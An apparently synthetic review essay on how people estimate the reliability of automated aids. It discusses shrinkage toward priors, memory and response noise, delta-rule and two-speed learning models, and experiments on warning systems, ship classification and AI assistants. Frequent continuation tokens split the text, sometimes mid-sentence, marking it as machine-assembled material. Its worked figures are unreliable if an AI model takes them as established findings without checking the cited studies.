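A recency effect does not prove that someone believes in change. Yu and Cohen reanalyzed an experiment in which people pressed buttons to identify letters shown in random order. Participants responded faster when a letter continued a run, and this effect was as strong late in the session as early on. Someone who believed the probabilities were fixed should have grown less sensitive to runs. *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning* likewise attributes such behavior to a default assumption that the world changes abruptly.

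Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, offer a different explanation. Their participants watched lightning strike one of two rods 200 times, then predicted the next 200 strikes. Each rod's probability of being struck stayed constant within each imaginary town, and the experimenters announced every move to a new town. People still favored the rod that had just been struck, at every probability from 5% to 95%. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues argue that maintaining precise beliefs takes mental effort, so people let old observations fade. But nobody told the participants that the probability was constant within a town, so some may have expected it to change.

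### Underestimating a good aid without overweighting its errors

If people judge a 95% reliable aid to be 87% or 90% reliable, they may be giving its errors too much weight. But a moderate prior or noisy answers can produce the same estimates.

Suppose a user expects an aid to be right 70% of the time, gives this expectation the weight of 20 cases, and then sees 38 correct outputs in 40. Her ideal estimate is (14 + 38)/60, or 87%, which is below the observed 95% because her initial expectation still counts. Statisticians call this effect shrinkage. It raises estimates of poor aids: after 20 correct outputs in 40, the same user would estimate 57% rather than 50%. Shrinkage lasts longer in people who revise their beliefs too cautiously, and Biswas and colleagues' participants revised theirs only about half as far after each case as the ideal rule prescribes.

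Memory errors can have a similar effect. *The Bayesian Sampler* describes a model by Costello and Watts in which people misremember a fixed share of successes as failures and the same share of failures as successes. If that share is 5%, a 95% success rate is remembered as 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. According to *Individual differences in the perception of probability*, estimates of observed frequencies often lean toward 50%, whether people judge colored dots, letter sequences or the lengths of sounds. So the tendency is not specific to automated aids or to errors.

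People's average estimate of an aid's reliability can also fall below what they believe because answers cannot exceed 100%. If three users all believe that an aid is 95% reliable but answer imprecisely, one might say 85%, another 95%, and the third, who would have said 105%, has to say 100%. Their average is 93%. Strickland and colleagues model this imprecision as a bell curve around the person's belief, cut off at 0 and 100. With a spread of 10 points, a belief of 95% produces an average answer of 90%. They estimated average spreads of 10 to 21 points across their experimental groups.

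That calculation assumes that estimates are as noisy near 100% as in the middle of the scale. *Noise in Cognition* reports that repeated probability estimates varied most around 50% and followed a binomial distribution, as counts in a small random sample do. Binomial noise shrinks toward the ends of the scale and does not bias the average, so the scale-end effect may be smaller than the bell curve implies.

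Real overweighting behaves differently as cases accumulate. In a model by Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, successes and failures add different amounts, wₛ and w_f, to the two sides of the beta count. They model trust, but the same formula can describe an estimate of reliability. With a fixed reliability r, it settles at:

rwₛ / [rwₛ + (1 − r)w_f]

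If each error counts double, this equals r/(2 − r). The estimate for a 95% reliable aid settles at 90.5%, and seeing more cases doesn't change it. The next table compares the explanations. It assumes that the aid's record matches its reliability exactly and, except in the top row, that the user has no prior.

| Cause | 50% reliable aid, 40 cases | 95% reliable aid, 40 cases | 95% reliable aid, 2,000 cases |
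|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 70% worth 20 cases | 56.7% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| 5% of cases misremembered | 50% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Answers with a 10-point spread | 50% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Errors count double | 33.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

An experiment with only a 95% reliable aid could hardly tell the last three causes apart. Testing a 50% reliable aid separates them, because only error overweighting produces a large underestimate at that reliability. Longer experience helps to identify a prior unless the user thinks that reliability can change, in which case the prior never loses its influence, as Yu and Cohen's model implies. For example, a user who is sure that an aid is now 95% reliable, but sees a 10% chance that its reliability will change before the next output to a value that averages 70%, should give that output a 92.5% chance of being right.

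Estimates after every case allow a more direct test. Suppose a user's estimate drops from 90% to 80% after an error and rises to 82% after the next success. The drop is five times as large as the rise, but the error moved the estimate 11% of the way to 0 and the success moved it 10% of the way to 100, so the two outcomes had almost the same weight. If the error had lowered the estimate to 60%, it would have moved it a third of the way to 0, over three times the fraction for the success. That would suggest that the user overweighted the error, unless the user had reason to think the aid had changed. In that case, a few correct outputs should restore most of the loss.

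## Experiments that compare estimates with actual reliability after a period of use

In the simplest experiments on perceived reliability, people use an aid for a while and then say how often it was right. Their answers are usually too low. Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang (2001) reported this for an automated diagnostic aid, and Chen and colleagues (2018) reported it again. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite both studies in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* and still treat underestimation as the usual result for aids that make some errors.

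Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect automation to be perfect, so errors stand out and count for too much. But a high expectation should by itself raise the estimate of the aid's reliability, because an ideal learner would treat it like a set of imagined successes. The explanation therefore works only if disappointment lowers the estimate by more than the expectation raised it.

### An hour with a 95% reliable aid

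In 2006, Sanchez found that drivers of the simulated farm vehicle underestimated the reliability of its obstacle-warning system, which was right in 229 of 240 events (95.4%), and listed four earlier studies with the same result. A short record can't explain a large underestimate here, because after those 240 events an ideal learner with a flat prior would put the system's reliability between about 92% and 97%.

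Estimates varied widely even among drivers of the same age who had seen the same errors, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, judging from Sanchez's test statistics. Because no estimate could exceed 100%, this variation probably made the average estimate lower than the actual reliability.

Drivers may also have counted different events from those the experimenter counted. Half of them had a system that mostly gave false alarms, and half had one that mostly missed obstacles:

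| | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 50 | 50 |
| Correct silences | 179 | 179 |
| False alarms | 10 | 1 |
| Misses | 1 | 10 |
| Right in all 240 events | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Right in the 61 events with an alarm or an obstacle | 82% | 82% |

Three-quarters of the events were correct silences, 15-second periods with no obstacle, when the warning light stayed white. If the driver did nothing, no message appeared, so she could confirm that the system was right only by looking outside, and she could not steer while she looked. A driver who ignored these periods would have estimated the system's reliability at 82%, whichever kind of error it made. That is 13 points too low by the experimenter's definition, but it is accurate for the events she had reason to notice. Ignoring these periods would also help explain why the two groups' average estimates differed by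 only about 2 points.

The training may have slightly lowered the drivers' expectations. Sanchez told them that the system was "very reliable, but not perfect" and then had them practice with it for five minutes. During practice, the system gave eight correct alarms and one false alarm and missed one event, so errors were more frequent than in the following hour.

### Four days with a 75% reliable aid

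Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2015), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, had people use an aid that was right 75% of the time while doing two tasks at once, for two days in one experiment and four in another. Beforehand, they told some participants that the aid was 60% reliable, some 75% and some 90%. Participants' initial expectations matched what they had heard.

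People who had heard "60%" gave estimates below 75% throughout each experiment. After the first day, the estimates of people who had heard "90%" did not differ significantly from 75%. According to Zhang and colleagues, people who had heard the correct figure also underestimated the aid's reliability.

Cautious learning can't easily explain that last result. Someone who expects 75% and then sees 75% should answer 75%, however much weight they give to their expectation. The cutoff at 100% also matters less here, because if answers vary by 10 points around a belief of 75%, it lowers their average by less than a quarter of a point. Faulty memory could contribute, since people who misremember one outcome in 20 would recall a success rate of 72.5%. People who count every error twice would estimate 60%. Both causes would produce underestimates, so only the size of the underestimate could help to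 separate them.

The "90%" group's results count against the idea that high expectations cause underestimation. If disappointment with the aid lowered people's estimates, this group should have given the lowest ones, but its estimates were the most accurate. A defender of the idea could reply that 90% still implies some errors, and that people who expect errors may forgive them.

Two opposite biases might also have canceled out in the "90%" group. Suppose a user gives the 90% figure the weight of 100 cases and counts each error she sees double. After 100 cases with a 75% reliable aid, her estimate would be about 73%, which looks well calibrated. After 400 cases it would fall to 65%, because the initial figure would have less influence. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found no significant departure from 75% after the first day, even in the four-day experiment, so this explanation works only if people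 gave the initial figure much more weight. But a group's average estimate can be several points off without differing significantly from 75%. If individual estimates varied as much as those of Sanchez's drivers, the average of 20 people would have a standard error of 2.5 points.

The groups that heard "60%" and "90%" both started 15 points from the aid's actual reliability, and an ideal learner would correct both errors at the same pace. The "90%" group corrected its overestimate within a day, but the "60%" group had not fully corrected its underestimate after four days. So something other than slow learning was probably keeping the estimates down.

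### Good aids and poor aids

An earlier experiment by Sanchez and colleagues (2004) compared aids that were 60%, 80% and 100% reliable. As Sanchez describes the results, older adults gave lower estimates for the 60% aid than for the 80% aid, but younger adults' estimates for the two did not differ.

| Study | Actual reliability | Estimates after use |
|---|---|---|
| Sanchez | 95.4% | Mostly too low |
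| Barg-Walkow and Rogers, told "60%" | 75% | Too low throughout |
| Barg-Walkow and Rogers, told "75%" | 75% | Too low |
| Barg-Walkow and Rogers, told "90%" | 75% | No significant error after the first day |
| Sanchez and colleagues (2004), older adults | 60% and 80% | Lower for the 60% aid |
| Sanchez and colleagues (2004), younger adults | 60% and 80% | No difference between the aids |

The younger adults gave a common estimate for both aids, which can't have been right for both because one was 60% reliable and the other 80%. If they answered 70%, they overestimated the poorer aid by 10 points and underestimated the better one by 10. If they answered 55%, they underestimated the aids by 5 and 25 points. Any common estimate would be 20 points more pessimistic for the better aid than for the poorer one. Shrinkage toward a moderate expectation would produce this pattern. But a small experiment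 can miss a real difference, so the younger adults may have been somewhat more responsive than this comparison suggests.

The evidence for underestimation is therefore better for fairly good aids than for poor ones. All the aids in the table were right at least 60% of the time. Testing an aid that is right only 30% or 40% of the time would help identify the cause of underestimation, because shrinkage should lead people to overestimate such an aid's reliability, while error overweighting should lead them to underestimate it.

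Researchers have a practical reason to avoid testing less reliable aids, because people may perform worse with an aid than without one when its reliability is below roughly 70–75% (Wickens and Dixon, 2007, cited by Zhang and colleagues). But chatbots and other general-purpose aids can be very good at one kind of question and poor at another, so users do encounter low reliability. The students in Jones and colleagues' study seem to have greatly overestimated the reliability of a chatbot that was always wrong, although they gave a rating rather than a percentage.

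### People who expect automation to be trustworthy

Researchers can change an aid's reliability during a session to see how much each person's estimate changes with it. Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso, in *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), had 225 people use an automated aid to look for weapons in 200 X-ray images of luggage. Zhang and colleagues report that the aid was 60%, 80% or 100% reliable at first and that all three versions were 80% reliable later. Participants' estimates responded to the changes.

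People who generally expected automation to be trustworthy responded more strongly than others, both when the aid improved and when it got worse. A higher starting point alone would not produce this result. Suppose two ideal learners expect reliabilities of 90% and 60%, and each gives this expectation the weight of 20 cases. If the aid's reliability changes after 100 images and the learners then see another 100, their estimates would move as follows:

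| Initial expectation | Aid falls from 100% to 80% | Aid rises from 60% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.3% to 90.0% (down 8.3) | 65.0% to 71.8% (up 6.8) |
| 60% | 93.3% to 87.3% (down 6.1) | 60.0% to 69.1% (up 9.1) |

The optimist's estimate falls further than the pessimist's when the aid gets worse, but rises less when the aid improves. Pop and colleagues' optimists responded more than the others to both changes, so they must have differed in how they learned as well as in their starting estimates.

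The difference may depend on what people blame for an error. Pop (2013) reported an earlier version of the research, with 176 participants, in a thesis also titled *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation*. Pop concluded that people with high expectations were more sensitive because they attributed errors to the situation rather than to the aid. The later article supports this explanation, because the difference between people with high and low expectations disappeared when the researchers manipulated what participants saw as the cause of the errors.

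Pop and colleagues argue that people who excuse an aid's errors learn more from its record because looking for outside causes helps them understand when the aid does well and when it does badly. A screener who blames a miss on a cluttered bag learns that the software may do worse on cluttered bags, while one who concludes that the software is bad has a reason to stop paying attention to it. Looking for outside causes should help most when the situation really is to blame. If the software itself develops a fault, a screener who habitually blames the bags could take longer to discover it.

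Pop and colleagues describe their subject as the calibration of trust, but a stronger response to a change in reliability improves calibration only if it brings the estimate closer to the aid's actual reliability. When an aid's reliability falls from 100% to 80%, a person who lowers their estimate from 95% to 65% has responded more than one who lowers it from 95% to 80%, but the first person's estimate is now 15 points too low.

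Age also affects estimates, though not in a consistent direction. Sanchez's statistics imply that adults aged 65 to 75 rated the 95% reliable warning system about 4 points higher than adults aged 18 to 24. Sanchez suggests that older adults gain more from a good aid and credit it for that. In the 2004 experiment, only the older adults distinguished the 60% aid from the 80% aid. Sanchez also cites a luggage-screening experiment by McCarley and colleagues (2003), in which younger and older adults gave similar reliability estimates but only the younger adults detected more with the aid.

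### Longer use and more noticeable errors

Longer use should correct an estimate that is wrong because the user has seen too few cases, but it won't help if she keeps noticing or remembering an unrepresentative selection. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases. A user who overlooks half of its errors and counts them as successes will estimate 90%. Another who notices every error but forgets a quarter of the successes will estimate 75%, because she remembers 60 successes and 20 errors. If their habits stay the same, they will give the same estimates after 1,000 cases.

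Exposure and salience (how noticeable the aid's errors are) need separate tests. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) varies both.

More exposure and more salient errors could affect responsiveness and calibration differently. If people begin with the same moderate expectation about every aid, more exposure should move their estimates apart and toward the true values, improving both responsiveness and calibration. If people notice only some of the errors, making errors more salient should lower their estimates, most of all for poor aids, which make the most errors. This would widen the gap between estimates of good and poor aids. Whether the estimates also became more accurate would depend on where they started, since users who were already too pessimistic would become more so.

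Users can notice an error because of its consequences, because an alarm sounds, or because they could easily have found the right answer themselves. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which people judged an aid less accurate after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. People could therefore give different estimates for two equally accurate aids after any length of use, if one of the aids fails on cases they find simple.

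In the longest test described here, by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, people who started with a low expectation still had a gap between their estimates and the actual reliability after four days. Sanchez's study gives some idea of how long people need to learn about one kind of output, although the evidence comes from how often they checked the system rather than from their estimates. For younger adults whose system erred mostly by missing obstacles, the alarms were almost always right. When the errors were spread over the session, these drivers still checked alarms about as often as the false-alarm group for the first 30 minutes, and less often only after that. The false-alarm group learned sooner that they could trust silences, and most of them had adjusted toward the end of those 30 minutes. Concentrating all the errors in the first half-hour did not speed up learning about alarms, even though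 it gave drivers more errors to learn from in the same time.

### Who took part and what they were asked

Many participants in this research are students who are new to the aid. Of the studies above, Sanchez's is unusual in including 60 people over 65. The 193 participants in Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues' *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) had an average age of 20.6. They chose between uninhabited vehicles for 120 missions with the help of an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable, and saw after each mission whether the aid had been right. Gegoff and colleagues name the use of novices as a limitation, because experts differ from novices in motivation and skill.

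Their participants rated trust on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 2.30 for the 65% aid and 3.14 for the 90% aid. The researchers had told one group that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" and the other that it was "highly reliable", so the groups' trust should have differed before the first mission. The large difference in ratings is therefore not clear evidence that participants learned from experience. Sanchez complains that researchers often overlook how much participants know about an aid's reliability in advance when comparing studies.

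Gegoff and colleagues calculated the percentages in that experiment in an unusual way, counting the aid as right only when it recommended the better vehicle and all its supporting information was accurate. Sometimes the aid recommended the better vehicle despite a mistake in the information. A participant who judged only the recommendations would therefore have seen a higher success rate than the researchers' figure. If they had asked her for a percentage, an accurate estimate of the rate she saw would have looked like an overestimate.

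Rules for excluding participants can also distort an average estimate. Zhang and colleagues had 36 students classify shapes with two aids, one 82% reliable and the other 50% reliable. They excluded four students who got fewer than half the difficult shapes right when the more reliable aid was wrong, because they judged that these students weren't paying attention. That may be true, but a student who thought the aid was nearly always right would also have followed its errors on difficult shapes. In a study of perceived reliability, the same rule could remove the people with the highest estimates and so lower the average.

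Laboratory sessions also make an aid's track record unusually easy to learn, because participants often use one aid at a time and receive feedback after every case. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, students used each aid for 400 trials in a separate session. In the second, they switched among three aids of different reliability in random order. The aids' reliability then had less effect on performance, and the correctness of each suggestion mattered more. People who switch between several tools at work may likewise find it hard to keep track of how reliable each one is.

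Most of all, a single estimate at the end depends on when the errors occurred. Sanchez's statistics imply that drivers who met all the errors in the second half-hour gave estimates about 9 points lower than the other drivers. In that half-hour, the system was right about 91% of the time for these drivers and 100% for those who had met all the errors earlier. An average gap of 9 points is therefore about what one would expect if people judged the system only on its latest half-hour. The gap came mainly from the older adults, so theirs was probably larger than 9 points. They may have forgotten the error-free first half-hour, or remembered it and concluded that the system had since broken down.

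## Estimates followed case by case

People may change their estimates many times during a session, which a single estimate at the end would not show. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) tracked these changes by asking students for an estimate after every case. Strickland and colleagues later analyzed the data from these two ship-classification experiments together with data from a third by the same group.

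Each student classified a ship herself and rated her confidence before she saw the aid's advice. She then accepted or rejected the advice, learned the correct answer and gave her estimate for the next ship. In seven of the eight groups, the aid's reliability changed during the session without warning:

| Group | Ships 1–40 | Ships 41–80 | Ships 81–120 | Ships 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 75% | 75% | – |
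| Low | 60% | 75% | 75% | – |
| Constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Start-high | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| Start-low | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| Small drop | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Medium drop | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Large drop | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |

On average, the students' estimates moved toward each new level of reliability but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. Their starting beliefs were also inaccurate. In the best-fitting model, the average starting belief was between 74% and 84% in the five groups whose aid began at 90% or 95%, even though three of those groups had heard that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. In the group that began with a 55% reliable aid, the starting belief was 67%, which was too high. The initial underestimation therefore occurred mainly with good aids, as did the underestimation in the studies that asked for estimates only at the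 end.

These starting values come from the model, because students gave their first estimate only after the first ship. The model puts the high group's starting belief at 78% and the low group's at 58%, although neither group had yet seen the aid or heard anything about its reliability. These figures probably include some of what students learned from the first few ships.

The latest outcome had a large effect on students' estimates, which were lower right after an error than right after a correct classification. Students could hardly have known it, but the aid was more likely to be right after an error, because the experimenters had fixed the number of correct classifications in each set of eight or ten ships. When six out of eight were correct, the chance that the next classification in the same set would be right was 6/7 (86%) after an error and 5/7 (71%) after a correct classification.

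Hutchinson and colleagues also found that students who had been through a period of low reliability gave lower estimates once the aid was reliable again. In the large-drop group, the aid classified 120 of the 160 ships correctly and was 90% reliable for the last 80. An ideal learner who assumed that its reliability was fixed would have ended with an estimate of about 75%, so the students' lower estimates don't show that they overweighted the errors.

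Students accepted the aid's advice more often when they thought it was more reliable than their own classification. But after a period of low reliability, their acceptance rates diverged from their estimates of its reliability. A researcher who inferred estimates from acceptance rates would therefore be most likely to get them wrong after the aid had performed badly.

### Slow and fast learning

Strickland and colleagues compared eight models of how students arrived at their estimates. They fitted each model separately to each of 240 students, because an average can hide how individuals learn. For example, if ten people's estimates each drop suddenly from 90% to 50%, but at different times, the average declines gradually.

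| Model | How the estimate develops |
|---|---|
| No learning | It stays the same apart from random variation |
| Fixed reliability | All cases count equally, as in the beta-binomial rule |
| Delta rule | It moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each outcome |
| Two-speed delta rule | It usually changes slowly but can switch to a faster-moving estimate |
| Recency sampling | The person recalls one past case, most likely a recent one |
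| Last or average | The person recalls either the latest outcome or the average of all outcomes |
| Matching sequences | The person recalls what happened after similar runs of outcomes |
| Step changes | It stays put until the evidence against it is strong, then jumps |

The delta rule is the fixed-fraction rule from the discussion of ideal learners:

new estimate = old estimate + α(outcome − old estimate)

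Here α is the learning rate. In the two-speed version, the person keeps two running estimates with the same starting value but different learning rates. She reports the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold. A large difference suggests that the aid has changed, so she then reports the fast one.

In the high group, the average starting value was 0.78, the learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the threshold was 0.31. A student with exactly these values would respond to two errors and a success as follows:

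| Event | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0 | 78% |
| Error | 75.7% | 50.7% | 25.0 | 76% |
| Error | 73.4% | 33.0% | 40.4 | 33% |
| Correct | 74.2% | 56.4% | 17.8 | 74% |

The first error barely changes her answer. The second takes the difference past the threshold, and her answer falls by 43 points. After one correct classification, her answer is almost back to where it was before the drop.

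Strickland and colleagues compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The two-speed rule had the best total score in seven of the eight groups. It came second in the start-low group because of one student with an unusual pattern of answers. The ordinary delta rule fitted reasonably well but could not reproduce both the strong reaction to the latest outcome and the slow movement over many ships. A low learning rate made the reactions too weak, and a high one made the estimates follow long-term changes too quickly.

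The slow rate accounts for much of the lag. At 3% per case, an estimate takes about 23 cases to close half the gap to the aid's actual reliability. Suppose a student in the start-high group began at that group's average of 74% and used only the slow estimate. Her estimate would be about 89%, 65%, 86% and 64% at the ends of the four phases, while the aid's reliability alternated between 95% and 55%.

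Learning rates varied greatly between students, so the example with two errors may not match any one student. With about 30 students per group, the published standard error for the high group's fast learning rate implies a standard deviation of about 0.33 around the mean of 0.35. For a student with a fast rate of 0.60 and the other values unchanged, the first error alone would have reduced the reported estimate from 78% to 31%.

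The best-fitting model was clear for 83% of the students. Among these students, one of the two delta rules fitted best for 26% to 61% of each group, and the step-change model for up to 37%. The fixed-reliability model fitted best for no more than 9% of any group, so hardly any students behaved like the standard ideal learner. However, that learner assumes that reliability is fixed, which was wrong for seven of the eight groups.

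The model without learning fitted 47% of students in the small-drop group and a smaller share in the other groups. Strickland and colleagues suggest that some students may not have tried to learn. But students in the small-drop group had been told that the aid was 90% reliable, which was correct for 120 of their 160 ships, so anyone who kept to that figure would have been accurate most of the time.

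Some researchers attribute the influence of recent cases to fading memories. In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues built a model that stores each experience and gives more weight to recent ones and to ones that resemble the present case. They compared it with 16 people searching aerial images, who could choose before each search between a 70% reliable aid and a slower one that was always right. On average, both the model and the people overestimated the reliability of the 70% reliable aid, whereas people usually underestimate an aid's reliability.

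One reason may be that participants saw fewer of the aid's failures than its 70% reliability implies. Information such as the age of the aid's data helped them predict when it would fail, and they often chose the other aid in those cases. The ship experiments didn't allow this selection, because students saw the aid's answer for every ship.

### Updates half the expected size

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues suggests that people learn too cautiously. Their simulated assistant correctly answered 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every case.

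Biswas and colleagues compared how much participants changed their estimates after each outcome with how much an ideal learner with the same starting belief would have changed them. A slope of 1 between the two would mean that people changed their estimates as much as they should on average. The slope was 0.52 with the strictest quality checks and between 0.47 and 0.49 with looser ones. So when an ideal learner would have lowered the estimate by 20 points, participants typically lowered it by about 10.

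The calculation depends on how firmly each participant held her starting belief. Biswas and colleagues inferred this from her answers about an imagined next case, and small inaccuracies in those answers greatly change the inferred firmness. Suppose a participant starts at 70% and gives this belief the weight of 4 cases. If the next output is correct, her estimate should rise to 76%. If she instead answers "80%" when asked to imagine a correct output, her starting belief appears to have the weight of only 2 cases, while an answer of "72%" implies a weight of 14.

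Suppose two participants with this same belief answer "80%" and "72%". The AI then makes an error, and both lower their estimates by 14 points, as they should. But the calculated ideal is a drop of 23 points for the one who said "80%" and about 5 points for the one who said "72%". The best-fitting line through zero has a slope of 0.69, even though both learned perfectly. Random error in the quantity on the horizontal axis flattens the line, which statisticians call attenuation.

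Noise in the elicited priors could therefore explain part of the measured caution. The looser checks let in more questionable answers and gave slightly lower slopes, as attenuation would predict, but the differences were within the statistical uncertainty. Biswas and colleagues also assigned a default weight of 5, 10 or 20 cases to participants whose answers were unusable. This hardly changed the slope, but it doesn't rule out attenuation because the other participants kept the weights inferred from their own answers.

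Noise in the starting estimate has the opposite effect and raises the slope. If a participant believes 70% but carelessly enters 90%, her next answer will probably be much lower. The calculated ideal also moves down, because it starts from the same 90%. Her first change therefore looks more like the ideal one.

Even without noise, the slope compares people's actual reactions with the reactions they predicted. A participant may say that she would lower her estimate of the AI by 20 points after an error, then lower it by only 10 when one happens. She may have learned too cautiously from the error, or she may have exaggerated how much an error would affect her.

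### How a reaction can be both too large and too small

People in the ship experiments reacted strongly to the latest outcome, while Biswas and colleagues found reactions half as large as they should have been. The same person could show both patterns. After each case, an ideal learner who knows that reliability is fixed closes a smaller fraction of the gap between their estimate and the outcome, whereas the delta rule always closes the same fraction. The next table compares a learning rate of 10% with the ideal rate for someone whose starting belief carries as much weight as 3 cases.

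| Case | Ideal movement toward the outcome | Movement under the delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 7 | 10% | 10% |
| 40 | 2.3% | 10% |
| 120 | 0.8% | 10% |

This person reacts too little to the first six cases and too much to every case after the seventh. Biswas and colleagues' tasks stopped after ten cases, while the students in the ship experiments saw 120 or 160.

A large reaction can also be short-lived. In the worked example of the two-speed rule, the student's estimate fell from 78% to 76% after the first error and to 33% after the second, then rose to 74% after a success. An ideal learner who also started at 78%, and gave that starting belief the weight of 3 cases, would have moved to 59%, 47% and 56%. The student's estimates were therefore 17 points too high, 14 points too low and 18 points too high. A researcher who looked only at the second error would conclude that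 she overreacts, while one who compared only her first and last estimates would conclude that she hardly learns.

The fixed-reliability ideal is a fair standard for Biswas and colleagues' tasks, because each had a fixed accuracy. Most of the ship classifiers changed in accuracy, so comparing the students with that ideal would exaggerate how badly they learned.

### Carrying an estimate to another task

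People who use one assistant for several tasks may form a general opinion of it. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants whose final estimate in one task was 10 points higher began the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. They had not yet seen the assistant do the new task, and its accuracy there was unrelated to its accuracy in the previous one.

Some of this relationship may reflect stable differences between people, because an optimist will give high estimates in every task. When Biswas and colleagues removed these differences by comparing participants only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer statistically significant.

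However, that analysis may have hidden real carry-over because each participant moved to a new task only twice. If a participant happens to start her second task with an unusually high estimate, her final estimate in that task will probably be high too, but she will probably start the third task with a lower estimate than she started the second. Across participants, this produces a negative relationship between the final estimate in one task and the starting estimate in the next, which can cancel a positive relationship from carry-over.

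The order of the tasks provides better evidence because the experimenters varied it. In a supplementary analysis by Biswas and colleagues, people's starting estimates for a task were about 5 points higher when the assistant had been 90% accurate on the previous task than when it had been 30% accurate. Optimism can't explain this difference. But the 90% task always involved pictures and the 30% task always involved grammar, so people may have been responding partly to the kind of task. An assistant that understands photographs might seem more capable in general than one that corrects sentences.

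Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational and argue that people should start afresh with each unrelated task. This standard is too strict for a real assistant. If a chatbot answers seven out of ten grammar questions wrongly, a new user has some reason to doubt its travel plans, because the same system produces both. How much she should carry over depends on how closely the system's abilities are related, and participants had no information about that.

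Higher estimates also made people more willing to let the AI answer. An estimate 10 points higher raised the odds of doing so by about 23% for grammar, 15% for travel planning and 12% for pictures. Biswas and colleagues attribute the weaker effect for pictures to people already handing over many of those questions, which left little room for an increase. Among people with the same estimate, the odds of handing over a picture question were about three times those for a grammar question.

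Self-confidence had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction. People would show roughly this pattern if they compared the AI's chances of being right with their own, and it agrees with what Hutchinson and colleagues found about accepting advice on ships.

### First impressions

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, found that people who knew the subject gave higher estimates to an aid that started well and ended badly than to one that started badly and ended well. If recent cases counted most, the reverse would be expected. They analyzed data from 111 people who reviewed a simulated program's identifications of insects and other arthropods in 40 photographs. The program was right 19 times (47.5%). Some participants saw all the correct identifications first, and others saw all the errors first. About half had taken at least a year of university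 courses in entomology, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

The experienced participants gave higher accuracy estimates when the errors came last. A delta-rule learner who started at 70% with a learning rate of 3% would do the opposite, finishing at 44% if the errors came last and 65% if they came first. The participants differed from this learner because, as their trust ratings during the session showed, those who saw the correct identifications first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared, while those who saw the errors first began with low trust and raised it only slightly. They did so even though the program's last 19 answers were all correct.

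Of the 27 experienced people who saw the errors first, 8 wrote that their trust had increased and 5 that it had decreased, while 11 said they had distrusted the program throughout. One noticed that the program had become much more accurate but could not forget misidentifications that were "too scandalous".

Unlike the students in the ship experiments, these participants weren't told whether each identification was right. They had to judge that themselves, so someone who already distrusted the program could doubt a correct answer or stop checking carefully. The kind of mistake may have mattered too. An entomologist who sees a program confuse two very different animals may reasonably conclude that it lacks basic knowledge, and later correct answers might not remove that concern.

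The novices overestimated the program's accuracy whatever the order, probably because they couldn't recognize many of its errors. An entomologist had chosen the areas highlighted with each answer, picking the parts of the animal she would use to identify it herself, so a novice could see a sensible explanation beside a wrong name. People who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can learn almost nothing from the order in which they appear.

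The experienced participants also differed from Sanchez's older drivers, who gave lower estimates when the errors came late. The drivers' system had a fairly good record even in its worse half-hour, whereas Nourani and colleagues' program began with either 19 correct answers or 21 errors in a row, which made for very different first impressions.

### Aids that improve or decline

Trust ratings often do not track changes in an aid's reliability. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the ratings of 80 people did not change significantly over the session, whether the aid was improving or declining. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback on their performance, yet their trust fell whether the aid declined or improved. Their performance still rose and fell with the aid's reliability,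 so its advice must have influenced their answers.

These results concern trust, so people may still have noticed the changes. When Pop and colleagues raised or lowered the reliability of a luggage-screening aid, people's estimates moved in the same direction. But changes can be hard to notice. Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes*, using people who monitored a simulated robotic arm in virtual reality.

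Small declines are especially hard to detect because they may look like bad luck. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment by three of the same researchers in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches. Participants first learned an aid's usual reliability, either 75% or 90%, over at least 60 cases. They then checked its outputs in 100 more cases and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought its reliability had declined. It had either stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points, without any signal. Each participant did this 12 times, with different combinations of initial reliability, size of the drop and type of error.

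Their fitted model gives the following probabilities that a typical participant would have reported a decline:

| Initial reliability | Loss | Expected errors in 100 cases | Reported within 40 cases | Reported within 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 25 | 7% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 30 | 21% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 points | 35 | 49% | 91% |
| 90% | None | 10 | 2% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 points | 15 | 13% | 55% |
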